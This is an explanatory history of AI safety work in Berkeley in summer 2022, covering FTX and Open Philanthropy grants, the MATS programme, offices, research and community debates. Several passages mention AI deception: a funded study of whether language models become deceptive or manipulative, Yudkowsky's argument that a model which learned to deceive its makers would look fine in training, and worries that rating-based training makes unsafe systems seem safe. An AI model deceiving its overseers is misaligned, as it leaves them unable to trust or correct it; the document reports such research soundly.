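# AI safety in Berkeley in the summer of 2022, at the height of FTX funding

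## Grant records: who was in Berkeley in 2022 and who paid for the work

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It is the main part of what its practitioners call AI safety. In 2022, most of them had joined the field because they worried that future, far more capable systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. The field had perhaps a few hundred full-time researchers worldwide, and a large share of them lived in or near Berkeley, California.

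AI safety researchers came to Berkeley partly because several professors at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on the subject. The city was also the centre of the rationality community, the network around the website LessWrong, whose members had long argued about AI risk and clear reasoning. Research nonprofits had settled there too, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, so newcomers who wanted a mentor or a job had good reason to come in person.

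Much of the money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its members believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, partly by preventing human extinction, is a moral priority. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, was part of this movement and spent mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

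In 2022 a second fortune arrived. Sam Bankman-Fried had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and presented himself as an effective altruist who was earning in order to give. According to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*, he was the main source of money for the FTX Foundation, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. The foundation's longtermist grant programme, the Future Fund, lasted less than nine months:

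- 28 February 2022: the Future Fund launches and opens a three-week call for applications.
- Early April: it expands its regranting programme, in which outsiders recommend grants, from a pilot of 20 people to more than 100.
- June: it publishes its first account of where the money has gone.
- 11 November: FTX files for bankruptcy. A jury later convicts Bankman-Fried of fraud.

### How the Future Fund gave money away

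Fortune (2022) reported that the FTX Future Fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Its staff wanted to learn how to give well at that scale and used 2022 to test methods. The fund's June update (FTX Future Fund, 2022) described three channels for making grants.

The fund's staff liked regranting best of its grantmaking methods. The fund gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. When a regrantor recommended a person or project, staff screened the recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. They did not try to reassess its merits, and they usually approved it within 72 hours. One regrantor read a paper by a Berkeley law student, got in touch, and recommended a grant for full-time biosecurity work. Staff approved it within 24 hours, in time for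 the student to turn down a law firm's offer. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether it later funded the same projects itself. More than 50 other people, called "grant recommenders", had no budget, but they could use a simplified form and staff gave their recommendations some deference.

The Future Fund hoped its regrantors would know people its staff did not. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (leopold and Beckstead, 2022) had put new projects ahead of organisations that EA funders already supported. Speed and local knowledge suited a place like Berkeley, where a grantmaker could meet an aspiring researcher at lunch. But commenters on the June update warned that private regrantors might favour their friends and that applicants might invest in Bay Area socialising.

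The open call worked more like ordinary philanthropy but moved faster. It drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks. Staff decided most of them within about two weeks and funded 69, or 4% of the total. They had hoped to attract technology founders from outside EA but mostly failed. Most of the applications they wanted to fund came from EA members or people already working in the fund's areas.

Staff-led grants were the least experimental of the three channels and accounted for the most money. The fund's staff chose 25 recipients themselves, and their grants included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, itself a grantmaker, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The table below compares the three channels; its columns do not add up exactly because the fund rounded the figures.

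| Channel, to mid-June 2022 | Grants and investments | Money | Of these, for AI | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| Total | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

AI received about 15% of the money ($20 million of $132 million), less than the categories for effective altruism ($34 million) and biological risk ($30 million). Its share of the number of grants was higher, at 29%, because regrantors made many small AI grants. Across all causes, the fund made 119 grants under $50,000, or 45% of its grants. These averaged roughly $17,000 and totaled about $2 million, less than 2% of the money. More than 20 of them, ranging from $3,000 to $20,000, went to university students for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety.

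I would be a mistake to read the fund's influence on people off its dollar totals, then.

 Seventeen thousand dollars barely registers in a $132 million budget, but it could pay one student's rent and food for a summer in Berkeley.

The fund also made grants fastest in the spring, just before people arrived in Berkeley that summer. By mid-June it had awarded $132 million and had about $25 million of further grants close to agreement. By 1 September, according to Fortune, it had awarded $160 million.

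### How much went to AI safety

Stephen McAleese, who compiled an overview of AI safety funding from the funders' grant databases, estimates that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. McAleese stopped the count at 1 August because recipients had to return many later grants in the bankruptcy, and warns that the figure is too high if the fund never paid many of the grants it had promised earlier. But a copy of the fund's public grant lists from late July has only about $15 million of entries that plainly concern AI, even with Lightcone included. Grants missing from the lists or a broader definition of AI safety could explain the difference.

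If the estimate is roughly right, FTX was briefly a funder on Open Philanthropy's scale. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, though its annual totals vary because it often commits several years' money to an organisation at once. The next largest funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spends mainly the money of the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. By McAleese's figures, it gave about $53 million to AI safety from 2019 onwards, $30 million of it in 2023. That leaves at most $23 million for 2022 and all the other years together, which is less than the estimate for the Future Fund's five months.

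FTX's roughly $500 million in the AI company Anthropic was an investment, and not a Berkeley grant.

Most of the AI grants also went elsewhere, to universities such as Cornell and Columbia and to individuals and groups in several countries. The question for Berkeley is which of its institutions took FTX money and how much other funding they had.

### Lightcone and the university

Lightcone Infrastructure has the clearest connection to FTX. It runs LessWrong, and in 2022 it also ran the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace for people in AI safety and EA. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, says it received around $4 million in FTX grants, all in 2022. By the time FTX collapsed, Lightcone had spent almost all of it, mostly on the offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research. FTX also provided a $1 million escrow deposit for a property purchase, but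 Habryka does not count the deposit as Lightcone's money.

Only $2 million of this is on the fund's public list. In its later complaint, the bankruptcy estate dates one transfer to 3 March and the other five to 8 and 13 July, 18 August, 20 September and 3 October. Habryka accepts this timeline as roughly accurate.

Lightcone's offices opened in August 2021, half a year before FTX's Future Fund existed. Habryka calls Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund Lightcone's two biggest funders as of 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* reproduces an Open Philanthropy entry for $4.5 million over two years, dated September 2022, though the site marks the entry as having failed its source check. Spread evenly, that would be $2.25 million a year, compared with $4 million from FTX in one year. FTX therefore probably paid for a large part of what Lightcone did in 2022.

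The fund classed only one staff-led grant as AI, and it was for $5 million. Lightcone's $2 million grant was also staff-led, so it must be in another category, most likely effective altruism. The 15% classed as AI therefore leaves out money for the desks and websites that alignment researchers used.

The fund recommended $800,000 for Anca Dragan and $600,000 for Sergey Levine, both professors at UC Berkeley. Dragan's project was to develop algorithms that learn what people value by interacting with them, and whose results would still hold in new situations. Levine's was to study whether large language models could become deceptive or manipulative when combined with offline reinforcement learning, which trains a system to pursue rewards using recorded data instead of live trial and error.

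Before FTX became involved, Open Philanthropy had recommended $1,450,016 for a four-year AI safety project under the same two professors, involving about a fifth of each professor's time and four graduate students. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, also listed Johannes Treutlein, Alexander Pan and Erik Jones among the researchers it was supporting, all three for work at UC Berkeley. Research of this kind follows academic schedules and would have looked much the same to a visitor with or without FTX funding.

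The July lists have a few smaller Berkeley entries:

- $155,000 for a machine learning competition set in the game Minecraft, which the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university research groups, was to administer
- $100,000 for BERI to hire a second core operations employee
- $60,000 for a six-week summer residency on AI safety
- $28,500 for one person's summer of alignment research

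These grants, together with Lightcone's $2 million and the two professors' grants, total about $3.7 million. The list omits half of Lightcone's money, and adding it brings the FTX grants traceable to AI safety in Berkeley to somewhat under $6 million.

### MATS and the other summer programmes

The programme that people most associate with that summer has different funders. It is the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS, then called SERI MATS after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative), which pairs newcomers with alignment researchers. Its second cohort came to Berkeley in the summer of 2022, and *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) listed Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Beth Barnes among the mentors.

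Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $1,008,127 for this cohort, paid through BERI. A later Open Philanthropy grant page dates the support to April 2022, and the amount includes a revision from January 2023. *April 2023*, the payout report of the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller EA grantmaker, lists another $316,000 from that fund in June 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. If the same share of the $316,000 is attributed to Open Philanthropy, it provided close to nine-tenths of the combined $1.32 million.

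The available records suggest that Open Philanthropy, rather than FTX, paid for the MATS programme. The Future Fund's public lists have no grant to MATS, and neither Open Philanthropy nor the Long-Term Future Fund mentions FTX as a co-funder. A regrantor could still have supported individual scholars, since the Future Fund made dozens of small AI grants that it never listed.

MATS was growing quickly on Moskovitz and Tuna's money, and it kept growing when Bankman-Fried's money disappeared. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for the first MATS programme, and its support grew fivefold for the second. In November 2022, the month FTX went bankrupt, it recommended $2,047,268 for the third cohort through BERI (Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*) and $1,538,000 through another nonprofit (Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support*), about $3.6 million in all. It also gave $457,380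 to Conjecture, an AI company, for a London extension to a cohort that had started in Berkeley.

Redwood Research planned a machine learning bootcamp in Berkeley for 15 August to 2 September and advertised it to people interested in alignment (Buck and Nadeau, 2022, *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*). Redwood had run the previous one with Lightcone in January, for 28 participants. Redwood does not appear on the Future Fund's lists, but Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have supported it. The largest FTX grant to a summer course in AI safety, up to $490,000 for the ML Safety Scholars Program, paid for as many as 100 students to study online.

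### Grants missing from the public lists

All of this relies on lists that the Future Fund never completed. The fund had made 262 grants and investments by mid-June, but the late-July copy has only 112 entries. The gap is widest for small grants. The copy has 14 entries under $50,000, while the fund had reported 119 such grants a month earlier. Grants of that size might have paid for a student's flight and a room in a shared house, so the lists are least complete for the grants most relevant to the summer of 2022.

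Some larger sums are missing too. No entry seems to match the $5 million staff-led AI grant. Longterm Wiki notes that the Alignment Research Center disclosed FTX funding, but the center is not on the July list. A reader of the fund's website asked at the time why one grant had disappeared from it. Other funders' records also had gaps. Fifty-two recipients of Long-Term Future Fund grants between January 2022 and April 2023, who received $1.41 million in total, asked Bergal and colleagues not to publish reports about them.

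A listed grant was also not necessarily paid. Most of the Future Fund's entries record only that it "recommended" a grant. Some recipients were still waiting for money when FTX failed, so the figures listed for them are what they were promised. For Lightcone, unusually, there is both a figure from its head and a court document listing transfer dates.

The money that other people spent because they expected FTX's to keep coming is harder to trace. Believing that a billion dollars a year may be on its way gives a funder less reason to save and a graduate less reason to worry about quitting a job. The best numerical clue comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, which raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for longtermist projects. Bergal and colleagues calculated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have failed the new standard.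 FTX cannot account for all of that, since Open Philanthropy's available capital had fallen over the same year. Still, those grants depended on a sense that money was plentiful, to which FTX had contributed, and they would not appear in any list of FTX grants.

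## Programme records: what people did that summer

MATS left the fullest record of any programme in Berkeley that summer. Ryan Kidd, Victor Warlop and a third organiser announced it on 27 April 2022 in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. They set a deadline of 15 May and later moved it to 22 May.

### The MATS cohort

Each mentor wrote a set of selection questions, and anyone applying to two mentors had to answer both sets. The organisers wanted applicants with some technical research experience and about as much knowledge of the field as someone who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. They said they would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

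They planned the summer like this:

- 6 June to 1 July: online reading and group discussion of one research agenda, about 10 hours a week
- 4 to 15 July: a research sprint with a mentor, to test whether the two suited each other
- 25 July to 16 September: eight weeks of intensive research in Berkeley

Only scholars whose sprint went well would go on to Berkeley, with at most ten days' notice. Foreign students were to come on B-1 business visas, which can take months for people from countries outside the US visa waiver scheme. Some must have had to apply before they knew whether they had a place.

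The organisers believed that many capable people stayed out of alignment research for mundane reasons, such as unstable finances and a low tolerance for risk. The money might have reassured cautious applicants, although admission in stages can't have helped. Scholars were to get $6,000 for completing the reading and the sprint and another $16,000 at the end of the programme, with housing, office space and other expenses also paid. If all 31 scholars received both stipends, the total was $682,000, about half of the cohort's $1.32 million in known grants.

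The organisers thought nobody yet knew which approach to alignment would work, so they wanted scholars spread over many research agendas that would not all fail together. They also thought scholars learned research better by working one-to-one with a mentor than by reading, and that mentors' time was the programme's scarcest resource, so they let mentors set the questions, shape the programme and leave whenever they liked. They expected scholars who shared houses and offices to give each other ideas, as they thought had already happened in the first, smaller cohort.

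MATS now calls the summer of 2022 its first full-scale programme and counts 31 participants and 7 mentors, from organisations including OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The April announcement named six mentors: Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. MATS now says the online part lasted five weeks, whereas the April plan had four weeks of reading and a two-week sprint. The organisers may have changed the calendar after April, or someone may have misremembered it later.

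MATS now describes the scholars' work as independent research, but in April 2022 the organisers preferred newcomers to spend their first few months on a mentor's agenda, where they might be useful as research assistants. Both seem to have happened, depending on the scholar.

MATS had seven mentors for 31 scholars, an average of four or five scholars per mentor. Scholars had little other individual help, because MATS only introduced staff for one-to-one research support the following winter, according to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*. In its announcement for that winter's cohort, *SERI MATS Program*, MATS promised one or two hours a week with a mentor. If the summer was similar, scholars spent far more of their week with each other than with their mentors.

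### Offices and houses

Most of the scholars probably worked at the Lightcone Offices. Ben Pace, who ran the offices with Habryka, recalled in January 2023 that MATS had brought in many people for two and a half months. The winter cohort had only just arrived by then, so he presumably meant the summer one. Habryka explains in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that the office existed because LessWrong users increasingly said in interviews that they lacked collaborators and good feedback, and new website features could do little to provide either.

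Lightcone set up the offices in three weeks, in rented WeWork space that cost about one and a half times what it needed to. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Habryka and Pace estimate that 500 to 600 people used them over about a year and a half, including people who came once for a party. *An EA's Guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area*, which two members of the local EA group wrote that summer, gives figures of about 40 people working there in a given week and about 140 with access. Keycard records missed guests, who by Lightcone's estimate added 30 to 50%, so nearer 50 or 60 people may have come in a typical week. The offices were probably busier once the MATS scholars arrived.

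The offices cost about $110,000 a month: $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink, and $5,000 for contractors' time. That is $1.32 million a year, or about $1.4 million including roughly $75,000 of Lightcone's own staff time. The food alone cost between $600 and $900 a month for each weekly user.

A questioner on the EA Forum, asking about Lightcone's 2022 income, put the offices' operating costs at $3 million. That is more than double the sum of the monthly figures and looks too high. In mid-2023 Habryka put a year's combined spending on the offices and Lightcone's rented houses at $2.25 million, including some salaries. Subtracting $1.4 million for the offices would leave about $850,000 for the houses, though his year may not match the calendar year and the offices had closed by the time he wrote.

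Lightcone called these houses Lighthouses. There were at least two, and Lightcone paid for their rent, cleaning and repairs. One had closed by January 2023 and another was due to close when its lease ended. Pace and Habryka don't say who lived in them or what residents paid, and the MATS organisers don't say whether the housing they promised was in a Lighthouse.

Many other visitors stayed in group houses, which typically held three to nine people. The Lodge and the Burrow hosted monthly dinners for the local EA community. By 2 August the Lodge was full for several weeks and was asking people not to write. A single room within 15 minutes' walk of the offices cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month, and half of a shared room cost $900 to $1,200. In September, *How to Get Housing in Berkeley* (rajlego, 2022) listed a Facebook housing board and a spreadsheet of spare rooms, and rajlego offered to ask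 around for newcomers. Three months in a single room cost about $5,000, much less than the average small grant from the Future Fund.

### Who else was in town

The other main office was Constellation, also in downtown Berkeley, which Redwood Research ran for its own team of about 30 and for staff of other organisations. In July 2022 it had no application form for outsiders. Its tenants included people from Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund, and two organisations with FTX grants, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Lightcone. Grantmakers therefore shared an office with people they funded.

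AI Impacts, which studies the likely course and effects of AI, was also on Constellation's list that summer. By January 2023 it was one of three organisations with their main office at Lightcone, along with the research nonprofit FAR and the start-up Encultured. It must have moved or kept desks in both places, so the January list doesn't reliably show who was at Lightcone in July.

Redwood's machine learning bootcamp was due to overlap with weeks four to six of MATS in Berkeley. An EA Communications Fellowship also brought people to the city. The ML Safety Scholars course was held online.

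Other visitors came without any programme. Local organisers had encouraged EAs to spend the summer in the Bay Area, and 53 people later answered a survey about their visits.

### What the research was about

Several scholars published as soon as the sprint ended. Four posts dated 18 July 2022 link to the MATS announcement, and one of them, written for the programme, summarises Hubinger's ideas. Another, *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, addresses the question behind what became the cohort's best-documented project.

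A language model learns to predict text. If it does nothing else and has no goals of its own, a user could get useful work from it by choosing the start of a document whose likeliest continuation is useful. One example is the title page of an alignment paper from a future in which researchers have had decades to think. But a good predictor might predict that AI systems, some with bad intentions, will write most papers by then, and continue the paper as such a system would. Hubinger, then at MIRI, worked with collaborators on which openings could avoid this. They published the results in 2023 as *Conditioning Predictive Models*, and MATS's *Johannes Treutlein* lists Treutlein, a scholar that summer, as a co-author.

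Treutlein's follow-up paper, for the UAI 2023 conference, took up a related problem: a prediction can change the thing it predicts. Say a forecaster announces a probability *p* that a bank will fail, and the announcement frightens depositors, so that the true probability *f* becomes 0.2 + 0.5*p*. Announcing 40% is honest, because the true probability is then 40%. Now score the forecaster by squared error, which rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence. The expected penalty is

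(*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

The first term is the penalty for being wrong, and the second is the penalty for the outcome being uncertain. An honest forecast gets a total penalty of 0.24. A forecaster who lies and announces 0% gets only 0.20, even though the bank then has a 20% chance of failing, because calmer depositors make the outcome more predictable.

Treutlein and his co-authors proved that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, a scoring rule can make the best answer arbitrarily close to honest. With more than two possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee this. The result holds for any forecaster, human or machine. The idea of conditioning a pure predictor has held up less well, since companies now train their models heavily to carry out tasks, and such a model may no longer be just predicting text.

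John Wentworth's agenda started from physics. Predicting how a sealed gas will push on a distant wall requires knowing its temperature and pressure, but not where each molecule is. Wentworth hypothesised that most of the world can be summarised in this way, and that any capable learner will arrive at roughly the same summaries. If so, an AI system would have its own versions of human concepts such as "tree", and perhaps of more important ones, and researchers could look for them.

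In 2022 this was mostly an intuition with some partial mathematics. Wentworth and David Lorell have since given it a cleaner form. Take two large batches of flips of the same biased coin. Either batch is enough to work out the bias, and once the bias is known, one batch doesn't help predict the other. Suppose another observer uses a different summary that also makes the batches independent of each other. Because the bias can be worked out from either batch, it would have to be independent of itself given that summary, which is possible only if the summary already determines the bias. Large finite batches satisfy these conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell have versions of the proof for that case. Whether the concepts inside real AI systems satisfy the conditions is an empirical question.

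Thomas Larsen, a scholar in Wentworth's stream, wrote a more immediately useful overview with the forecaster Eli Lifland. Published in August 2022, it described what each group in technical alignment was doing and why the group thought this would help. The groups disagreed about both the main problem and how to solve it, which fits the organisers' belief that the field had no agreed approach. Surveys like this go out of date quickly, and other writers have since published newer ones.

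Shard theory dates from the same summer but apparently did not come out of the MATS cohort. Its main authors, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, were not among the mentors announced in April, though both were listed for the winter. Pace remembered the shard theory teams as one of the few groups at the Lightcone Offices that really invested in each other.

Some researchers were asking what a system trained with rewards comes to want. Many worried that it would want the reward itself. Turner argued in July 2022 that reward only strengthens whatever computation came just before it. In September, Pope and Turner proposed that people's values form this way, as a collection of "shards", or tendencies that activate in particular situations. For example, a baby rewarded with juice learns to reach for juice when it sees some. If so, a designer might be able to instil good values without writing a perfect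 reward.

The theory remains more a research programme than a tested result, but it led to experiments. In 2023 Turner's team studied a network trained to find cheese in a maze and found that they could make it largely ignore the cheese by editing its internal activity. Turner and others then applied related methods to language models. One resulting paper, by a scholar from the summer 2023 cohort, won an award at ACL 2024, according to MATS.

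MATS's page for summer 2022 lists two better-known papers that probably came from later work. One is about strange words that made GPT models misbehave, and the other is about how small networks learn a piece of algebra. The page dates both to 2026, but they came out in February 2023. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins said the work on strange words came from the preceding two months. Neel Nanda, the algebra paper's senior author, appears among the winter mentors but not in the April list.

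### Where the scholars went

Larsen continued his work at MIRI, founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, and is now at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Treutlein started a doctorate at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. Megan Kinniment joined ARC's evaluations project, which later became the independent evaluator METR, according to MATS's *Megan Kinniment*. Jay Bailey went home to Australia and got funding for a project with someone he had met in the programme. He later worked at the UK AI Security Institute, then moved to Arcadia Impact. His own account is in MATS's *Jay Bailey*.

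A fifth case, Dane Sherburn, who later joined OpenAI, is harder to date. MATS's *Dane Sherburn* places him in an "Autumn 2022 Cohort" but then describes the summer cohort. His mentor was William Saunders of OpenAI. If both labels refer to the same cohort, Saunders could be the seventh mentor missing from the April list.

These four or five impressive careers come from a group of 31, and MATS chose which alumni to feature. It has said that its list of alumni projects is incomplete and that many others had yet to meet its criteria for inclusion. Someone who spent the summer in Berkeley and then went back to a software job would be unlikely to appear.

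The featured scholars may also have been heading for the field anyway. Kinniment had already worked on independent projects with a grant from the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Future of Life Institute included Treutlein in its 2022 list of researchers it was supporting at UC Berkeley. Universities usually settle doctoral places in the spring, so he may have had his before the programme began. He makes a narrower claim for MATS, that it matched him with Hubinger, whose projects he would otherwise have found harder to join. Larsen says he learned alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone, and that he would otherwise have been studying an abstract mathematical theory because he liked the maths. Both accounts are believable, but neither man can know what he would have done without the programme.

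A fairer test would be to follow up the applicants who narrowly missed a place. With admissions as strict as the organisers intended, some of them were probably strong, and what they did next would give the best available guess at what the scholars would have done without MATS.

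## First-hand accounts: the mood of the summer

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded MIRI, wrote on the site that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should try to die with slightly more dignity. Although he posted this on April Fools' Day, only the title and one of the answers in the post were jokes, according to a clarification he endorsed.

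### Yudkowsky's two posts

"Death with Dignity" was partly about motivation. If the chance of survival is close to zero, doubling it still leaves it close to zero, and few people can work hard for that. Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress in log odds, so that a researcher in a nearly hopeless position would still have something to work for. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds earns one bit of "dignity". Going from one in a million to two in a million earns about as much dignity as going from one in three to one in two, although the first adds a millionth to the chance of survival and the second adds a sixth.

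Yudkowsky also warned against acting out of desperation. Some people reasoned that everyone would die if their plan failed, so they might as well assume it would work. He replied that people who think this way never make just one such assumption. Someone who makes three, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real. He also told readers not to lie to keep others calm, and not to rob banks to help the poor, because the harm would outweigh the good once all the consequences were counted.

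One LessWrong reader said Yudkowsky's post had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on living with the idea of doom. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, was willing to assume that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. But he found Yudkowsky's framing demotivating and depressing, so he thought it was unlikely to help him do that. The "outs" in his title are the cards that could still win a losing hand.

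John Wentworth, the MATS mentor, later said he wouldn't be surprised if most people who entered the field between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of this post. Habryka reproduces the remark in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Newcomers told Wentworth that they hadn't realised how dire things looked, or that they had thought MIRI was dealing with it. Wentworth was guessing from occasional conversations, and ChatGPT, which came out in the middle of the period, may also have drawn people in. His guess probably doesn't describe the summer's MATS scholars very well either, because their applications closed seven weeks after the post and the organisers wanted people who already knew the basics. The post may have affected most of these scholars' mood more than their plans.

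On 5 June, Yudkowsky (2022) gave his reasons for pessimism in the 43 numbered points of *AGI ruin*. He argued that engineers normally learn from failure, but a sufficiently powerful misaligned system would kill everyone, so people would have to get alignment right on the first try that mattered. They could train such a system only in safe conditions, and would have to hope that its good behaviour carried over to dangerous ones. A system that had learned to deceive its makers would look fine in training. The leading company could not prevent disaster by holding back, because he expected five others to have the same destructive capability within two years of the leader.

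Commenters on *AGI Ruin* pointed out that many alignment researchers expected dangerous abilities to arrive more gradually. Smaller disasters would then come first, and people could learn from them and get better at supervising the systems. Yudkowsky expected faster progress and a harder problem. Much of the disagreement is about whether there will be failures that people can survive and learn from.

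The last part of the list was the most discouraging for anyone about to spend a summer learning alignment. Yudkowsky thought most people in the field chose problems on which they could appear to succeed. He wrote that a billion dollars would "produce mostly noise"; the Future Fund had talked of giving up to that much in its first year. He preferred that funders promise large rewards for good work, to be paid after it was done. He also found it hard to feel hopeful about anyone who had needed someone else's argument to notice the problem, a group that probably included many of his readers. He conceded that talented people in their twenties who had done the reading had better odds than a random person.

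### Confidence and the argument over spending

The FTX Future Fund's regrantors sounded much more cheerful. In its June update, the fund quoted one who had become less complacent and now asked "how can I make that happen?" when a good project didn't exist. Another had started encouraging people to change careers or begin new projects, even if a different funder would suit them better. A third said regranting made it easier to "overcome learned helplessness".

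The fund chose these remarks, which probably came from its more active regrantors. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. The staff had also worried about resentment over who got a budget. They chose participants partly at random, advised them on how to talk about the programme, and reported little trouble.

By that summer, effective altruists had been arguing about money for months. On 12 April, George Rosenfeld (2022) wrote in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* that he now answered more objections about the movement's spending than about its ideas. People, including some committed members, asked him why a charity movement was paying for transatlantic flights to conferences, or sending well-off students to an Airbnb for the weekend.

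Besides appearances, Rosenfeld worried about how the money would affect people's judgement. He imagined a first-year student who reads a free book and then learns that organising a longtermist group brings pay, travel and almost any resource the group could use. He wondered how hard that student would look for flaws in longtermism. He had met organisers who weren't convinced but went along with it for the money, and had heard people talk, perhaps jokingly, about pretending to be effective altruists to get a free trip. He also thought that people who took the money would find it harder to criticise those who gave it. Still, he thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile.

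His post drew 187 comments. One commenter had taken the movement's old reluctance to spend as a sign that its members didn't really believe what they said. If the work was as important as they claimed, they should have been willing to pay for a retreat that would bring in more people. Someone who did hiring reported that candidates asked more often why such important work didn't pay above the market rate than why it paid so well. Another commenter pointed out that frugality had worked as a signal of altruism because it was hard to fake, and that the movement now needed a new signal. Frugality had also kept out people with children or little money of their own.

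William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and advised the Future Fund, made the longest case for spending more. He remembered when the centre's staff worked in the basement of an estate agent's office, lived on baguettes and hummus, and earned £15,000 a year. He missed those days, but thought the movement was now more likely to fail by doing too little than by wasting money. He argued that critics notice bad projects but rarely notice when nobody starts a good one.

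MacAskill calculated that an introductory retreat costing $200 a person would pay for itself financially if each attendee had more than a one in 500,000 chance of being inspired to earn and give away $100 million. After FTX, he thought the real chance was far higher. He set aside the risk of harm here, but elsewhere in the post he took it seriously, advised against extravagance, and praised Bankman-Fried for being vegan and driving a Corolla. He also said that the available funding could fall a lot, "especially if FTX crashes".

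One commenter told MacAskill in a reply that he had missed the main danger, that money would attract people willing to deceive. The commenter predicted that within five years someone might work full-time on figuring out how to get money or status from a particular leader of the movement. Another writer on the EA Forum thought that people who wanted only money and power would tend to beat people who also cared about the cause, and would then hide what they were doing. Sceptics answered that funders still rejected most applicants and wanted to see results before paying again, but neither side had much evidence beyond anecdotes.

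Little of this was about Berkeley in particular, since most of Rosenfeld's examples came from student groups and conferences. But the MATS stipends and free housing would also have attracted some people who mainly wanted a paid summer in California, and it is hard to identify them from an application form.

### Accounts by visitors

Other people came because everyone else was coming. A commenter on *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, a post against treating the Bay Area as the movement's automatic centre, said that "tons of student organizers" had spent the summer in Berkeley for this reason. The commenter thought somewhere cheaper and more central, such as Barcelona, might have been a better choice originally, but that by 2022 moving would have taken the big organisations weeks or months of work.

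Some visitors who organised a local AI safety group outside Berkeley were glad they had made the trip. They wrote that finding housing, meeting people and learning through conversation had all gone very well, and that they had got a lot done.

*A noob goes to the SERI MATS presentations* is a diary of the end of the programme by someone who had not been a scholar. The diarist came in from the suburbs, feeling lonely and stuck on a pile of alignment papers. Except for a friend's talk about strategy, the diarist found most of the presentations hard to follow and struggled to see why a small technical change mattered. Afterwards the diarist played Go while someone improvised jazz on the piano, and talked with another friend about recovering from burnout.

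At the party that evening, two friends talked at length about tools for studying the inner workings of AI systems. One of them thought that kind of research did more harm than good. The diarist looked for a cosy conversation about something other than AI safety but didn't find a satisfying one. The next day the two of them ate leftover pizza at the Lightcone office while a friend packed to go home, and the diarist felt that an era was ending. The diarist hardly mentions impending doom, and the only spending they dwell on is an Uber fare they didn't want to pay.

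### Habryka's list

In October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, Oliver Habryka listed what was making him feel "a bunch of doom". He shared the list with office users the following January and published it later, so the October date depends on his own account.

He thought the Lightcone and Constellation offices, along with more money and status, had made the community's inner circles a lot worse. Although he ran one of the two offices, he worried about being left out of something important. He had also felt strong pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of Lightcone, and had given in to it. By October he thought this had probably been a terrible mistake.

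According to Habryka, many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley and said they did better after moving away or keeping some distance, though he didn't know whether their work had improved. The visitors who found the summer productive may also be right, because a newcomer can gain a lot from three months of conversation that might mostly interrupt someone who already has a research direction.

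Some of the list was about the research. Habryka found much alignment work suspiciously hard to tell from capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. He suspected that people liked to describe a project as both to get credit from two audiences. He worried most about training models on people's ratings of their answers, which could make an unsafe system seem safe and help companies sell it. The complaint applies less to the MATS cohort than to some of the field. Treutlein's proof about honest forecasts, for example, seems unlikely to speed up the development of commercial AI.

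Other entries were about what people felt able to say. Influential people had asked Habryka to delete or moderate LessWrong posts arguing that OpenAI didn't take alignment seriously, or that gene drives against malaria were a good idea. None of these people had first commented to disagree. He also felt that effective altruism's recruiting had pushed aside much of the older rationality community in the Bay Area.

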